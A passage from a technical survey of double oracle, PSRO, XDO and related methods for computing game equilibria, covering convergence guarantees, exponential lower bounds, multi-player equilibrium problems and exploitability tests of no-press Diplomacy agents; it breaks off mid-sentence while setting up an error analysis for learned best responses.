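McAleer and others introduced extensive-form double oracle (XDO) in 2021. The extensive form is the game written as a tree of moves. XDO lets a player combine moves from different policies by solving a restricted game in which the player may make, at each decision point, any move that some policy in the population makes there. A decision point is a situation as the player sees it, so positions that differ only in information hidden from the player count as one. After solving the restricted game, XDO computes a best response in the full game and adds its moves to the restricted game. In the coin-toss game, the third restricted game already contains all three moves in both cases. XDO solves each case separately and stops with an exploitability of zero.

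The limit on the number of rounds is far lower than in double oracle. A best response that uses only moves already allowed in the restricted tree cannot beat the restricted equilibrium, so in each round before the algorithm finishes, at least one player gains a new move at some decision point. The number of rounds therefore can't exceed the total number of moves across all decision points, which grows in proportion to the size of the game tree, not exponentially. According to McAleer and colleagues, mixing only at the start of the game can be exponentially worse, and self-play PSRO has the same drawback.

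Each round of XDO, however, requires more computation than a round of double oracle. The developer has to solve a restricted game tree that may grow nearly as large as the full game, whereas double oracle needs only a table of payoffs between policies. XDO's limit on the number of rounds is also proportional to the size of the tree, so it is of little practical use in limit Texas hold'em, which has $10^{14}$ decision points. A neural version, NXDO, uses learned responses, so the convergence argument, which assumes exact best responses, no longer holds.

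### What each proof delivers

Anyone judging a finished agent needs to know which strategy the proof covers. Under fictitious play and the online methods, it is the average strategy over all rounds that converges. For double oracle and its PSRO relatives, the proof covers a mixture over the population, so the developer has to keep every policy with nonzero probability in the mixture and draw one before each game. For XDO, it covers a strategy that randomises at each decision. None of these proofs covers the newest policy on its own. In the biased game, double oracle adds scissors last, and a developer who kept only that policy would deploy the most exploitable of the three moves.

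| Method | Main assumptions | What converges | Rate or limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Exact best responses to the averages | Average of all past policies | Gap at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$; no fixed exponent holds for all games |
| Double oracle; PSRO with the restricted equilibrium | Exact best responses, payoffs and restricted equilibria | Mixture over the population | At most the number of deterministic policies not yet included; exploitability may rise on the way |
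| Online double oracle | Exact best responses and payoffs | Average of the mixtures played | Gap of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ |
| Virtual double oracle | Exact payoffs; insertion cost at most linear in $k$ | Average of the mixtures played, against discovered policies only | Gap of order $\sqrt{k/T}$ |
| Anytime double oracle | Exact solution against an unrestricted opponent; new best responses whenever they exist | Least exploitable mixture over the population | Finite as for double oracle; exploitability never rises |
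| Anytime PSRO | Exact best response at every weight adjustment | Approximately least exploitable mixture over the population | Exploitability rises by at most $2\epsilon$ per round |
| Self-play PSRO | Exact best responses, added alongside the stochastic policies | Mixture over the population | Finite at best; no proven gain from the stochastic policies |
| XDO | Exact best responses and exact solution of the restricted tree | Strategy that mixes at each decision point | At most the total number of moves over all decision points |

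## How large a population may have to grow

The general limit on double oracle's training rounds is more than a million for a game with only 20 yes-or-no choices per player. Zhang and Sandholm gave what they believe are the first proofs that double oracle can take that long.

Zhang and Sandholm's string-guessing game, described earlier, is a fairly mild example, because its only equilibrium mixes all the strings and double oracle gets close to it quickly. They therefore also looked for games with a very simple equilibrium that double oracle fails even to approximate.

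### The bigger-number game

Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$ at the same time. If they pick the same number, neither scores. Otherwise the player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by one. The top number beats every other number, so always picking it is the only unexploitable strategy.

Suppose $M$ is the largest number in the opponent's mixture and has probability $q$. Picking $M+1$ always wins, and it earns 2 points when the opponent picks $M$ and 1 otherwise, for an average of $1+q$. Any larger number also always wins but earns only 1 point. The best response is therefore never larger than $M+1$, so the largest number in the two populations rises by at most one per round.

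If both players start with 0, double oracle climbs one number at a time. When both populations contain the numbers from 0 to $M$, the restricted game is a smaller bigger-number game in which both players pick $M$ at equilibrium. Both best responses are $M+1$, so the algorithm reaches the highest number after $n-1$ rounds. With random starting numbers, the larger of the two is on average two thirds of the way up the range, so at least $n/3$ rounds remain on average. Stopping early doesn't help, because in every round until the last, the restricted equilibrium loses 2 points per game to the next number, the worst possible result.

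This game can also be written as a very small program. Each player writes a number in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing the other's digits. The program only has to track whether the numbers are equal so far and, if they aren't, who is ahead and whether the final difference can still be one. A final difference of one requires the leader to write only zeros from then on and the other player only ones, as in 1000 and 0111 (8 and 7). There are five possible situations after each digit, or about $5k$ states for $k$ digits. With $k=20$, the program has about 100 states and the unexploitable policy is to write 1 every time, yet double oracle started from 0 takes 1,048,575 rounds to find it.

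The argument holds however the algorithm chose the mixture, so fictitious play and anytime double oracle, which also add only best responses to mixtures of saved policies, can climb no faster. Until the top number enters the population, it wins at least 1 point per game against every saved policy, so population exploitability stays at 1 or above whatever mixture the developer chooses. XDO's limit on rounds does not help here because the game tree has $2^k-1$ decision points per player, one for each string of digits the player might have written so far.

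A method could avoid this slow progress by adding policies that are not exact best responses. Writing 1 every time earns only half as much against $M$ as picking $M+1$ does, so an exact oracle never returns it before the last step. A neural network that had merely learned to write large numbers might find it immediately. The convergence proofs require an exact oracle, but using one makes progress in this game slow.

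### How much depends on tie-breaking

The bigger-number game needs no assumption about ties, because the restricted equilibria and best responses are unique in every round. Zhang and Sandholm's other examples have more restrictive structures, and most of them depend on double oracle making unlucky choices. The table lists all five examples, and "adversarial" there means that the algorithm always picks whichever of several equally good choices prolongs the run most.

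| Game | Structure | Policies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Assumptions | Gap that can persist for exponentially many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Zero-sum, fully observable | Exponentially many in $k$ | None | Exponentially small in $k$ |
| Bigger number | Zero-sum, hidden information | 1 | Random start | Constant |
| Weak bigger number | Zero-sum, fully observable | 1 | Random start, adversarial best responses | Constant |
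| Incrementing game | Not zero-sum, hidden information, tree | 1 | Adversarial start and restricted equilibria | Of order $1/k$ |
| $k$ tables | Zero-sum, fully observable, tree | 2 | Adversarial start, restricted equilibria and best responses | Of order $1/k$ |

In the weak bigger-number game, the larger number wins 1 point whatever the difference. Every number above $M$ is a best response to $M$, so the oracle's choices increase by one each round only if it picks among them adversarially. If it picked at random, double oracle would need about fifteen rounds for $n=2^{20}$.

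The last example is the only one that is both zero-sum and a game tree, the usual way to represent poker. Chance sends the players to one of $k$ tables, where each player chooses 0 or 1. At the first table, player 2 wins if the moves differ. At every other table, player 2 wins only if it plays 1 and player 1 plays 0, so player 1 should always play 1.

Suppose player 1 starts with a policy that plays 1 at every table. Player 2's moves at the other tables make no difference, so player 2 has $2^{k-1}$ equally good replies. An adversarial oracle adds these replies one at a time, and player 1 answers each with an exact copy. The copy wins at every table against that reply but loses at some table to the next one. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the restricted equilibrium keeps a gap of $2/k$ for at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds. With 20 tables, the gap stays at 0.1 for at least 524,288 rounds.

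Such a run depends on adding replies that gain player 2 nothing, so it ends if double oracle ignores any best response that gains less than some fixed amount. The other four examples still hold with that change. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the change guarantees a reasonable number of rounds in zero-sum game trees, and whether any tree forces an exponential run without adversarial choices. Their evidence against double oracle is thus much weaker for poker written out as a tree than for games that have hidden information and long sequences of moves and are defined by a short program, including most video games.

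### Rules that see only the restricted game

Most versions of PSRO choose the meta-strategy using only the table of payoffs between saved policies. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Junyu Zhang, Feihong Yang and colleagues proved that for every rule of this kind, every starting policy and every $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ policies per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all the remaining policies, which takes at least $N-1$ additions. The theorem assumes exact best responses.

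The proof fills in the game's payoff table as the rule runs. The rule uses only the payoffs between saved policies, so the rest of the table can stay blank until the rule has chosen a mixture. The proof then sets the next policy's payoffs so that it beats every earlier policy and is the best response to this mixture, but was not a best response to any earlier mixture. The last policy beats all the others and is therefore the equilibrium. If a saved policy already exploits the chosen mixture well enough, the construction adds nothing, and a rule that keeps choosing such mixtures never reaches the equilibrium.

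The theorem starts with a rule and constructs a game tailored to it, so it does not provide one game that defeats every rule. It also gives no reason to expect that a particular rule will do badly on a game someone wants to play. However, the bigger-number game started from 0 does defeat every rule, including rules that can see the whole payoff table, because the best response to any mixture of saved policies is at most one step up.

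A companion theorem shows how much the choice of mixture can matter. Take any rule and any odd number $S$ up to $N$. There is a game with an equilibrium that mixes $S$ policies, on which the given rule shows the worst-case behavior but another rule reaches an equilibrium within

$$\min\{S+2,\;N-1\}$$

rounds. ($S$ is odd because symmetric zero-sum games generally have equilibria with an odd number of policies.) With 100 policies and a one-policy equilibrium, the better rule takes 3 rounds and the bad one at least 99. The better rule first collects three policies, then plays mixtures of those three whose best responses are exactly the policies in the equilibrium. A rule that looks only at saved policies could hit on the same mixtures by luck, but finding them reliably takes payoffs from the full game, which developers of agents for large games don't have.

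Global PSRO, which the same researchers propose, is meant to estimate the missing information. In each round it takes the usual meta-strategy and random mixtures of saved policies, 16 mixtures in total in the experiments. It trains a response to each, using one network that takes the mixture as an input. It then estimates what population exploitability would be after adding each response, and adds the response with the lowest estimate. It also adds the policy it trained against the enlarged population's least exploitable mixture.

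On a suitably constructed family of games, the expected number of additions is at most

$$\min\left\{2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},\;N-1\right\},$$

where $K$ is the number of mixtures per round and $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture draws out a given missing equilibrium policy. With $K=16$, $S=1$ and $c=0.1$, the limit is about 4.5 additions. With $c=0.001$ it would be about 136, so in a game of 100 policies the guarantee is no better than adding them all. The constant depends on the game and nobody knows it in practice. No such bound could hold for all games, since Global PSRO also adds only best responses to mixtures of policies it already has and would climb the bigger-number game like everything else.

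The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two small poker games, on Liar's Dice, and on Goofspiel with 5 or 13 cards, giving each method the same number of game steps and averaging four runs. In 13-card Goofspiel, after 153.6 million steps, Global PSRO had an estimated population exploitability of 0.046. Ordinary PSRO with the restricted equilibrium had 0.193, anytime PSRO 0.191, and the best other method 0.132. Global PSRO fell below ordinary PSRO's final figure after a quarter of the steps. Its advantage shrank most when the researchers chose among the candidates at random or trained only one candidate, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from the selection step. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

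These figures are uncertain because both the mixture and the opponent used to test it in the large Goofspiel come from approximate training. The estimate can therefore err in either direction. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million, although the true population exploitability can't rise when a method only adds policies. Errors of that size are too small to change the ranking of the methods in this game, but they are comparable to the final figure.

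### Small populations exist but can be hard to find

Approximate equilibria of large games usually don't require large populations, so the size of a game alone rarely makes slow progress unavoidable. Ingo Althöfer in 1994, and Lipton, Markakis and Mehta in 2003, showed that a player with $N$ policies can come close to unexploitable play by mixing a number of them proportional to $\ln N$.

The argument takes $m$ random draws from an equilibrium strategy and mixes the drawn policies equally. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given opponent policy does better against this sample than against the full equilibrium by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $N$ opponent policies, the chance that any of them does is at most $Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, which is below 1 if

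$$m>\frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Some sample must therefore have an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. For $N=2^{20}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, 694 policies are enough. The formula gives much larger numbers for games with many decision points, because $\ln N$ grows in proportion to the number of decision points. For limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, it gives more than $10^{15}$ policies.

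The argument proves that a small population exists, but drawing the sample requires already knowing the equilibrium that the developer is looking for. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied how fast an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium if it can look up the payoff between any two policies and call exact best-response oracles, each in constant time. For games with $N$ policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, they give an algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time of order $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm, randomized or not, can in general take less than about $\sqrt N$ time, even if it only has to get within 1/4 of the game's value with probability above 2/3. Without best-response oracles, the time is proportional to $N$.

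The proof relates best responses to hill climbing. David Aldous showed in 1983 that some functions are hard to minimize even with an oracle that points from any solution to a better neighboring one. Hazan and Koren construct a game in which a best-response call only takes one such step. Their upper-bound algorithm resembles a method Aldous described, which samples about $\sqrt N$ solutions at random and improves on the best of them. If both players in the 20-digit bigger-number game started with the same 1,024 random numbers, the largest would be about 1,000 below the maximum on average, and double oracle would finish in about 1,000 rounds instead of a million. With 100 digits, this would still take about $10^{15}$ rounds.

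The lower bound applies to total running time. A round of double oracle takes longer as the population grows, because the algorithm has to list every policy in the mixture for the oracle, so the number of rounds could be much smaller than $\sqrt N$ without contradicting the theorem as stated. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) gives the bound as a constant times $\sqrt N/\log^3N$, and its proof adds running time for each policy in the mixture at every call. A method that keeps most of its policies from one round to the next could save the results for those policies, so that each policy adds to the running time only once. This suggests that the number of rounds must also grow roughly like $\sqrt N$, but neither paper states that version for population methods. The logarithms also matter when $N$ is small. For 20 binary choices, $\sqrt N/\log^3N$ is below 1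 before multiplying by the constant, and for 100 it is about a billion.

Much of the difficulty arises because a best-response oracle returns only one policy, with no information about how the others would have done. An oracle that returned every policy's payoff against the mixture would let a player use multiplicative weights, whose number of rounds grows only with $\ln N$. For $2^{20}$ policies with payoffs between −1 and 1, about 11,000 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, but the player has to update about a million weights in each round.

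Research on this stronger kind of oracle mostly concerns how the number of calls depends on accuracy. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (2024) proves that beating the classic rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ requires payoff information about both players' policies. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) reports that the best lower bound for zero-sum games with such two-sided information is of order $\varepsilon^{-2/5}$, ignoring logarithms, and covers only deterministic algorithms. At an accuracy of 0.01 that expression is about 6, against 10,000 for the classic rate, so the known bounds don't rule out much faster methods. Such methods are of little direct use in a game with too many policies to list.

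### Games with a short staircase

Better guarantees exist for games whose payoffs have a simple enough structure. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) studies a variant of double oracle in which the players take turns enlarging their populations. On its turn, a player computes an approximate equilibrium of the game in which it may use any policy but its opponent may use only saved ones. It then adds every policy that its own strategy in that equilibrium uses. The algorithm stops when a turn changes the restricted game's value by at most $\varepsilon$.

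The bound on its rounds doesn't depend on the number of policies, which may even be infinite. For games that end in a win or a loss, it uses the Littlestone dimension $L$, a measure from learning theory. Imagine questioning an unknown opponent by asking whether it beats one policy, then another, with each question depending on the earlier answers. $L$ is the largest number of questions for which every sequence of answers still fits some opponent. With $N$ possible opponents, $L$ is at most $\log_2N$, but it can be far smaller. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most

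$$C^{L/\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the game. Similar bounds hold for games with graded payoffs.

The proof also shows that in a long run, if the players could keep shifting the value in their favor, their successive mixed strategies would form a staircase, in which each strategy of one player does clearly better against all the opponent's strategies on one side of a dividing line than against those on the other. The learning-theoretic dimensions limit how long the staircase can be. The weak bigger-number game is almost entirely a staircase. If a tie counts as a win for player 1, each number beats exactly the numbers up to its own, and $L$ equals $k$, the largest value possible with $2^k$ policies. The bound is then exponential in $k$, consistent with Zhang and Sandholm's result.

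The bound is of little practical use, even for simple games. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exponent is 100 times $L$, so with $L=1$ and $C=2$ the bound allows about $10^{30}$ rounds. Assos and colleagues say that their algorithms often stop much sooner than the worst case. They note that, under standard hardness assumptions, even approximating the Littlestone dimension from a complete table of results takes more than polynomial time. A developer therefore has no obvious way to check that a large video game has a small Littlestone dimension. The result is mainly useful for explaining why double oracle can work in games with infinitely many policies.

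### What short runs in practice prove

Double oracle can work well in practice despite these lower bounds. Zhang and Sandholm themselves write that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong results even in games with far too many states to list, and cite StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego. However, nobody can compute exploitability in these games, so "strong" describes results against other players. A few hundred rounds may produce an excellent agent that is still far from an equilibrium.

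Where researchers have checked convergence, the number of rounds or policies has been small. McMahan and colleagues' robot game never took more than 47 rounds, and Global PSRO's final populations in 13-card Goofspiel contained about 60 policies, although their exploitability was only estimated. Real games also tend to have many policies that aren't worth playing against any sensible opponent, like the robot's long detours, whereas in the bigger-number game every policy is the best response to the one below it. This is a good reason to expect shorter runs in practice, but nobody has turned it into a condition that a developer could verify for a game like StarCraft.

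How developers end their runs also makes the reported numbers hard to interpret. A run that ends when the budget runs out doesn't show how many rounds convergence would have taken. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which uses double oracle to choose what a team of defenders can observe, notes that such algorithms more commonly stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than a set threshold between rounds. In the bigger-number game with both players starting from 0, that value is zero in every round. A developer using this rule would stop almost immediately and report fast convergence, even though the agent loses 2 points per game to the next number up.

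## Games with more than two players

The lower bounds on double oracle concern how long it takes to reach an equilibrium. With more than two players, reaching one may be of little use, because an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it.

### What an equilibrium stops guaranteeing

Three players each pick heads or tails at the same time. If all three picks agree, nobody scores. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 points and the other two gain 1 each. When everyone picks by tossing a fair coin, each player loses 2 points in a quarter of games and gains 1 in half, for an average of 0. Against two coin-tossers, heads and tails both earn 0 on average, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Random play by all three is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

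Suppose two of the players now agree always to match each other. The third player, still tossing its coin, matches them in half the games and loses 2 points in the other half, so it loses 1 point per game on average and each partner gains half a point. If the partners choose their common pick with a coin that only they can see, the third player can't do better with any other strategy. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. That condition covers every change the other side can make when there is only one opponent, but it doesn't cover changes that two opponents make together.

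The minimax theorem fails here too. Let $u_3$ be the third player's expected payoff. If the third player commits to a mixture first, two opponents who know it can both pick its less likely side, so the most it can secure is −1. If the opponents commit first and randomize independently of each other, the third player always has a pick that earns at least 0:

$$\max_{\sigma_3}\min_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}u_3=-1\;<\;0=\min_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_3}u_3.$$

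The game therefore has no single value from which to measure the third player's exploitability.

With more than two players, a strategy from one equilibrium can also lose to strategies from another. In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's strategy from any equilibrium is unexploitable, even if player 2's strategy comes from a different one. In the coin game, "everyone picks heads" is an equilibrium because anyone who switches to tails loses 2 points, and "everyone picks tails" is an equilibrium for the same reason. But a player who always picks heads loses 2 points in every game against two who always pick tails, although all three are using equilibrium strategies. Two runs of the same self-play program could easily produce one agent of each kind.

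### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Double oracle's stopping argument still works with more players, so the algorithm ends at a Nash equilibrium of the full game if its best responses and restricted equilibria are exact. The hard part is solving the restricted game each round. With 100 policies per player, its payoff table has a million entries for three players and $10^{14}$ for seven. Nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium of such a game in general.

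Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, a short program defines a huge network of one-way paths, in which each point has at most one predecessor and one successor. The solver gets the start of one path and has to find another endpoint. One must exist because the network is finite, but following the path to it may take exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. No one has found such a method or proved that none exists.

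Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this hardness begins with two players if their interests are not strictly opposed. It carries over to three-player zero-sum games because any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has only one possible move and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. This addition does not change how the other two should play. Two-player zero-sum games are therefore easy because they combine two players with opposed interests, and neither condition is enough alone.

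Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only partly. The sampling argument of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta also works outside zero-sum games, so a computer can in principle find an approximate equilibrium by trying every combination of mixtures built from a limited number of draws. But with 100 policies per player and an error of 0.1, the 231 draws that suffice in the zero-sum case already allow more than $10^{80}$ mixtures per player. In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) cite a proof that even approximating an equilibrium is intractable for some classes of two-player games, and they consider PSRO's reliance on Nash equilibria a key obstacle to using it in general games.

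These are worst-case results. They mean that nobody can guarantee in advance that the solver will finish, but they don't show that the restricted game of a particular board game is hard. A developer may well be able to solve one with three players and ten policies per player.

### Learning rules that miss the equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that for some games, no learning rule in a broad class eventually finds the equilibrium. A rule in this class maps the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones. It must be continuous and deterministic and cannot depend on earlier play, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily sophisticated and can even use every player's payoffs. For these rules, the proof contradicts economists' frequent reply to results about the difficulty of computing equilibria, which is that players will eventually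 find them anyway.

Milionis and colleagues use a demanding definition of convergence. A point is recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way, and the rule converges if the recurrent points are exactly the game's equilibria. Their example is a two-player game, not zero-sum, with three moves for each player. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. If play from every starting point settled on the loop, the space would need to have a hole, as the loop does. It has none, so play from some starting points must go elsewhere. In two-player zero-sum games the equilibria form a convex set, which has no hole, so this obstacle does not arise.

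The theorem has two limits. The game depends on exact coincidences between payoffs, and for any two-player game without them, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works. It chooses one equilibrium and moves straight toward it, slowing down as the players' possible gains from deviating shrink. They also prove a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, with errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, that still holds after small changes to the payoffs. But that version applies only to rules whose recurrent points are the entire set of approximate equilibria, so it doesn't exclude a rule that always ends at one of them.

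Biggar and colleagues point out that the strict definition also matters for exact equilibria. If each path only has to end at some equilibrium, a rule that heads straight for a chosen one works in every game, but its designer must already know an equilibrium. They therefore ask whether any rule can be "locally tractable", meaning that each step takes only polynomial time, even if the number of steps is enormous.

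They show that, in two-player games, a step of the straight-line rule cannot be computed quickly unless every PPAD problem has a fast solution. One step gives a direction, and the chosen equilibrium lies somewhere along it. They prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time, so computing the step quickly would be enough to find an equilibrium quickly. Under a similar assumption, they also rule out any locally tractable rule with an easily computed measure of progress that falls until play reaches an equilibrium. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no locally tractable rule reaches an equilibrium in every game unless PPAD problems are easy. They show that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

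The 2022 theorem covers smooth, deterministic self-play in which each update depends only on the current mixtures. It mostly doesn't cover population training, because a round of PSRO depends on all the policies saved so far, best responses jump abruptly from one policy to another, and reinforcement learning involves chance. The 2026 results are more relevant to the solver inside PSRO. A developer might replace the exact restricted equilibrium with an iterative rule that needs less compute, but no known rule of this kind works for every game with several players.

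Rules that use chance can do better. Milionis and colleagues mention one, due to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that almost surely reaches an approximate equilibrium. But Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that if each player knows only its own payoffs and the last round's moves, no rule reaches a pure equilibrium, one in which no player randomizes, in every game that has one. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) found in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that such failures are rare when there are many players with few moves each. Players who best-respond at random moments then reach a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of games that have one and in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its moves.

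That result offers little assurance about trained game-playing agents, because their games have few players and a huge number of policies. For this opposite case, Johnston and colleagues report that the property their proof relies on fails in a share of games that does not shrink to zero. They also give no bound on how long convergence takes.

### Weaker targets within reach

Regret still gives a guarantee with any number of players, but for a weaker kind of equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\mu$ over everyone's moves together, such that no player would gain by committing to one fixed move before the draw:

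$$\max_{a_i'}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\le \mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a)\big]\quad\text{for every player }i,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' moves. If every player keeps its regret low over $T$ rounds, the record of joint play comes close to such an equilibrium, and the most any player could gain is its regret divided by $T$. For multiplicative weights, the limit on each player's regret is the same whether there are two players or seven.

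With three players, low regret no longer makes a player's average strategy hard to exploit. In the coin game, suppose two partners toss one shared coin and the third player tosses its own. The third player loses 1 point per game, and no fixed pick would do better. Each partner gains half a point per game and would gain 0 if it switched to a fixed pick. This arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and learners with no regret could settle into it even though two players are exploiting the third.

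The correlation also disappears easily when a developer turns the record into an agent. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, proved that an idealized continuous-time fictitious play reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium with many players. They note that a network trained to imitate the average learns each player's strategy separately and loses the correlation between them. One of their methods therefore samples a single saved version to play all the opponents in a training game, which nobody can arrange when the opponents are strangers.

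Muller and colleagues replaced the Nash equilibrium in PSRO with alpha-Rank. Alpha-Rank builds a graph of every combination of the players' policies, with an arrow from one combination to another whenever a single player would gain by making that switch. A random walk follows the arrows, occasionally moving against them, and each combination is weighted by how often the walk visits it. These weights are unique and take much less computation to find than an equilibrium. In the coin game, alpha-Rank puts half the weight on all heads and half on all tails.

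Alpha-Rank does not work with ordinary best responses, even in a two-player game. Muller and colleagues give a zero-sum example with five policies. Policy X beats each of the others by a tiny margin, while the others beat one another by large margins. Starting from policy C, PSRO adds D, A and B, and alpha-Rank then gives A and B a third of the weight each and C and D a sixth each. The best response to that mixture is C, which is already in the population, so training stops without finding X, the only unexploitable policy.

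Their remedy is an oracle that picks the policy that beats the largest share of the mixture, regardless of margin. X beats all of it, while the next best policy beats half, so the oracle adds X. They prove that training with this oracle converges to alpha-Rank under some further conditions, and in poker with three to five players they found cases where it converged faster than approximate Nash solvers. But alpha-Rank describes where a group of adapting players tends to end up, and doesn't guarantee any one player a minimum payoff against the rest.

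To guarantee a limit on its losses, a player can treat all the others as a single opponent that tries to minimize its payoff. The game is then two-player and zero-sum, its value is the player's security level, and every proof for double oracle applies, provided the oracle returns the coalition's best joint policy. In the coin game the security level is −1. This limit is pessimistic, because in a seven-player game a coalition of six could probably reduce any agent's share to almost nothing.

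Finding the coalition's best policy can also be very hard. Anthony and colleagues mention two-team games alongside two-player ones as solvable in polynomial time, which is right if teammates share everything they know. If they don't, finding the best attack can be intractable even against an agent that does nothing. Suppose two partners are each shown a country on a map, chosen at random so that they see either the same country or two neighboring ones. Each partner names one of three colors without hearing the other. They win if they gave the same country the same color, or neighboring countries different colors. They can win every time only if three colors are enough for the whole map, and deciding that is NP-complete. When the attacker is a single player who remembers what it has seen, finding its best policy takes time proportional to the size of the game tree.

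### Exploitability tests on Diplomacy agents

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players simultaneously move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. One player's unit can support another's attack, so players need allies to make progress. Researchers have mostly studied the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

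Researchers usually test a Diplomacy agent by giving six of the seven seats to copies of it and the last seat to an outsider. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, define exploitability as the most the outsider could gain by playing differently from the copies, averaged over the seats. This definition doesn't cover outsiders who act together. Three copies of an agent that always picks heads in the coin game have zero exploitability, but if two outsiders replaced two of the copies and both picked tails, the remaining copy would lose 2 points every game. Anthony and colleagues add that agents could score well on this kind of test by playing fixed moves and uniting against anyone who departs from them.

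Gray and colleagues tested SearchBot, which approximates an equilibrium among a few promising moves on each turn. It had scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website. SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for training an exploiter against it, so they trained a fast network to imitate it and trained the exploiter against that network instead. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, which averaged less than 10% each. An exploiter scored at least 54% against the blueprint, the network that SearchBot builds on. The researchers think SearchBot itself is almost certainly harder to exploit than its imitation, but they did not measure this.

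They also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play 35 games against six copies of each agent. These experts averaged 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. A trained exploiter scored more than twice as much as the experts against the blueprint at the same level of randomness, so expert play can greatly underestimate how exploitable an agent is. The experts' low score against SearchBot is therefore weak evidence that it has no serious weakness.

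Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind attacked their own agents with a search that samples the opponents' likely moves and picks a good reply. The strongest exploiters won 48% of games. Training had made the agents much better against earlier programs, but it hardly changed the strongest exploit the researchers found. Sampling more of the opponents' moves strengthened the attack. Against one agent, the measured exploitability rose from 0.16 with one sample to 0.25 with two and 0.34 with four, so the true figure may be higher.

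*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that separately trained agents can settle on incompatible equilibria. Its agent, DORA, learned without human games, using a form of double oracle to discover new moves. The researchers trained it twice and seated one agent from each run with six from the other.

| One player | Six copies of | The one player's score |
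|---|---|---|
| Trained exploiter | Blueprint | at least 54% |
| Trained exploiter | Imitation of SearchBot | at least 42% |
| Human experts | Blueprint | 22.5% |
| Human experts | SearchBot | 5.7% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |

Two DORA agents produced by the same method each scored well below an even share when playing against six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this happens because a support order works only if it matches the supported move exactly, so an agent with different habits gets no help. None of the outside agents that scored poorly against six DORAs had trained against DORA, so their low scores don't show that it is hard to exploit. In a two-player version of the game, where DORA beat top human players, an exploiter trained against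 it won 90.5% of games.

None of the three groups trained two exploiters to work together against five copies of an agent, so their figures don't measure the kind of loss that the coin game illustrates. Even without collusion, an agent's score depends on which other agents are playing. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent that started from human games. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, far above an even share, but 3.2% against six DORAs.

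## When neural networks compute the best responses

Researchers trained exploiters against Diplomacy agents and found large weaknesses, but nobody knows how much more a perfect opponent would have won. The same uncertainty arises inside PSRO's training loop, because its proof assumes exact best responses, while in a large game each response is a network trained until its results levelled off or the budget ran out.

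### How the errors add up

Suppose a developer has a mixture $\sigma_1$ and has trained an attacker $\beta_2$ against it. In simulated games, the attacker gains $g$ over the value of the game. The number of games is finite, so this figure may be off by up to $\epsilon$. A true best response may gain up to $d$ more than the attacker does. Then

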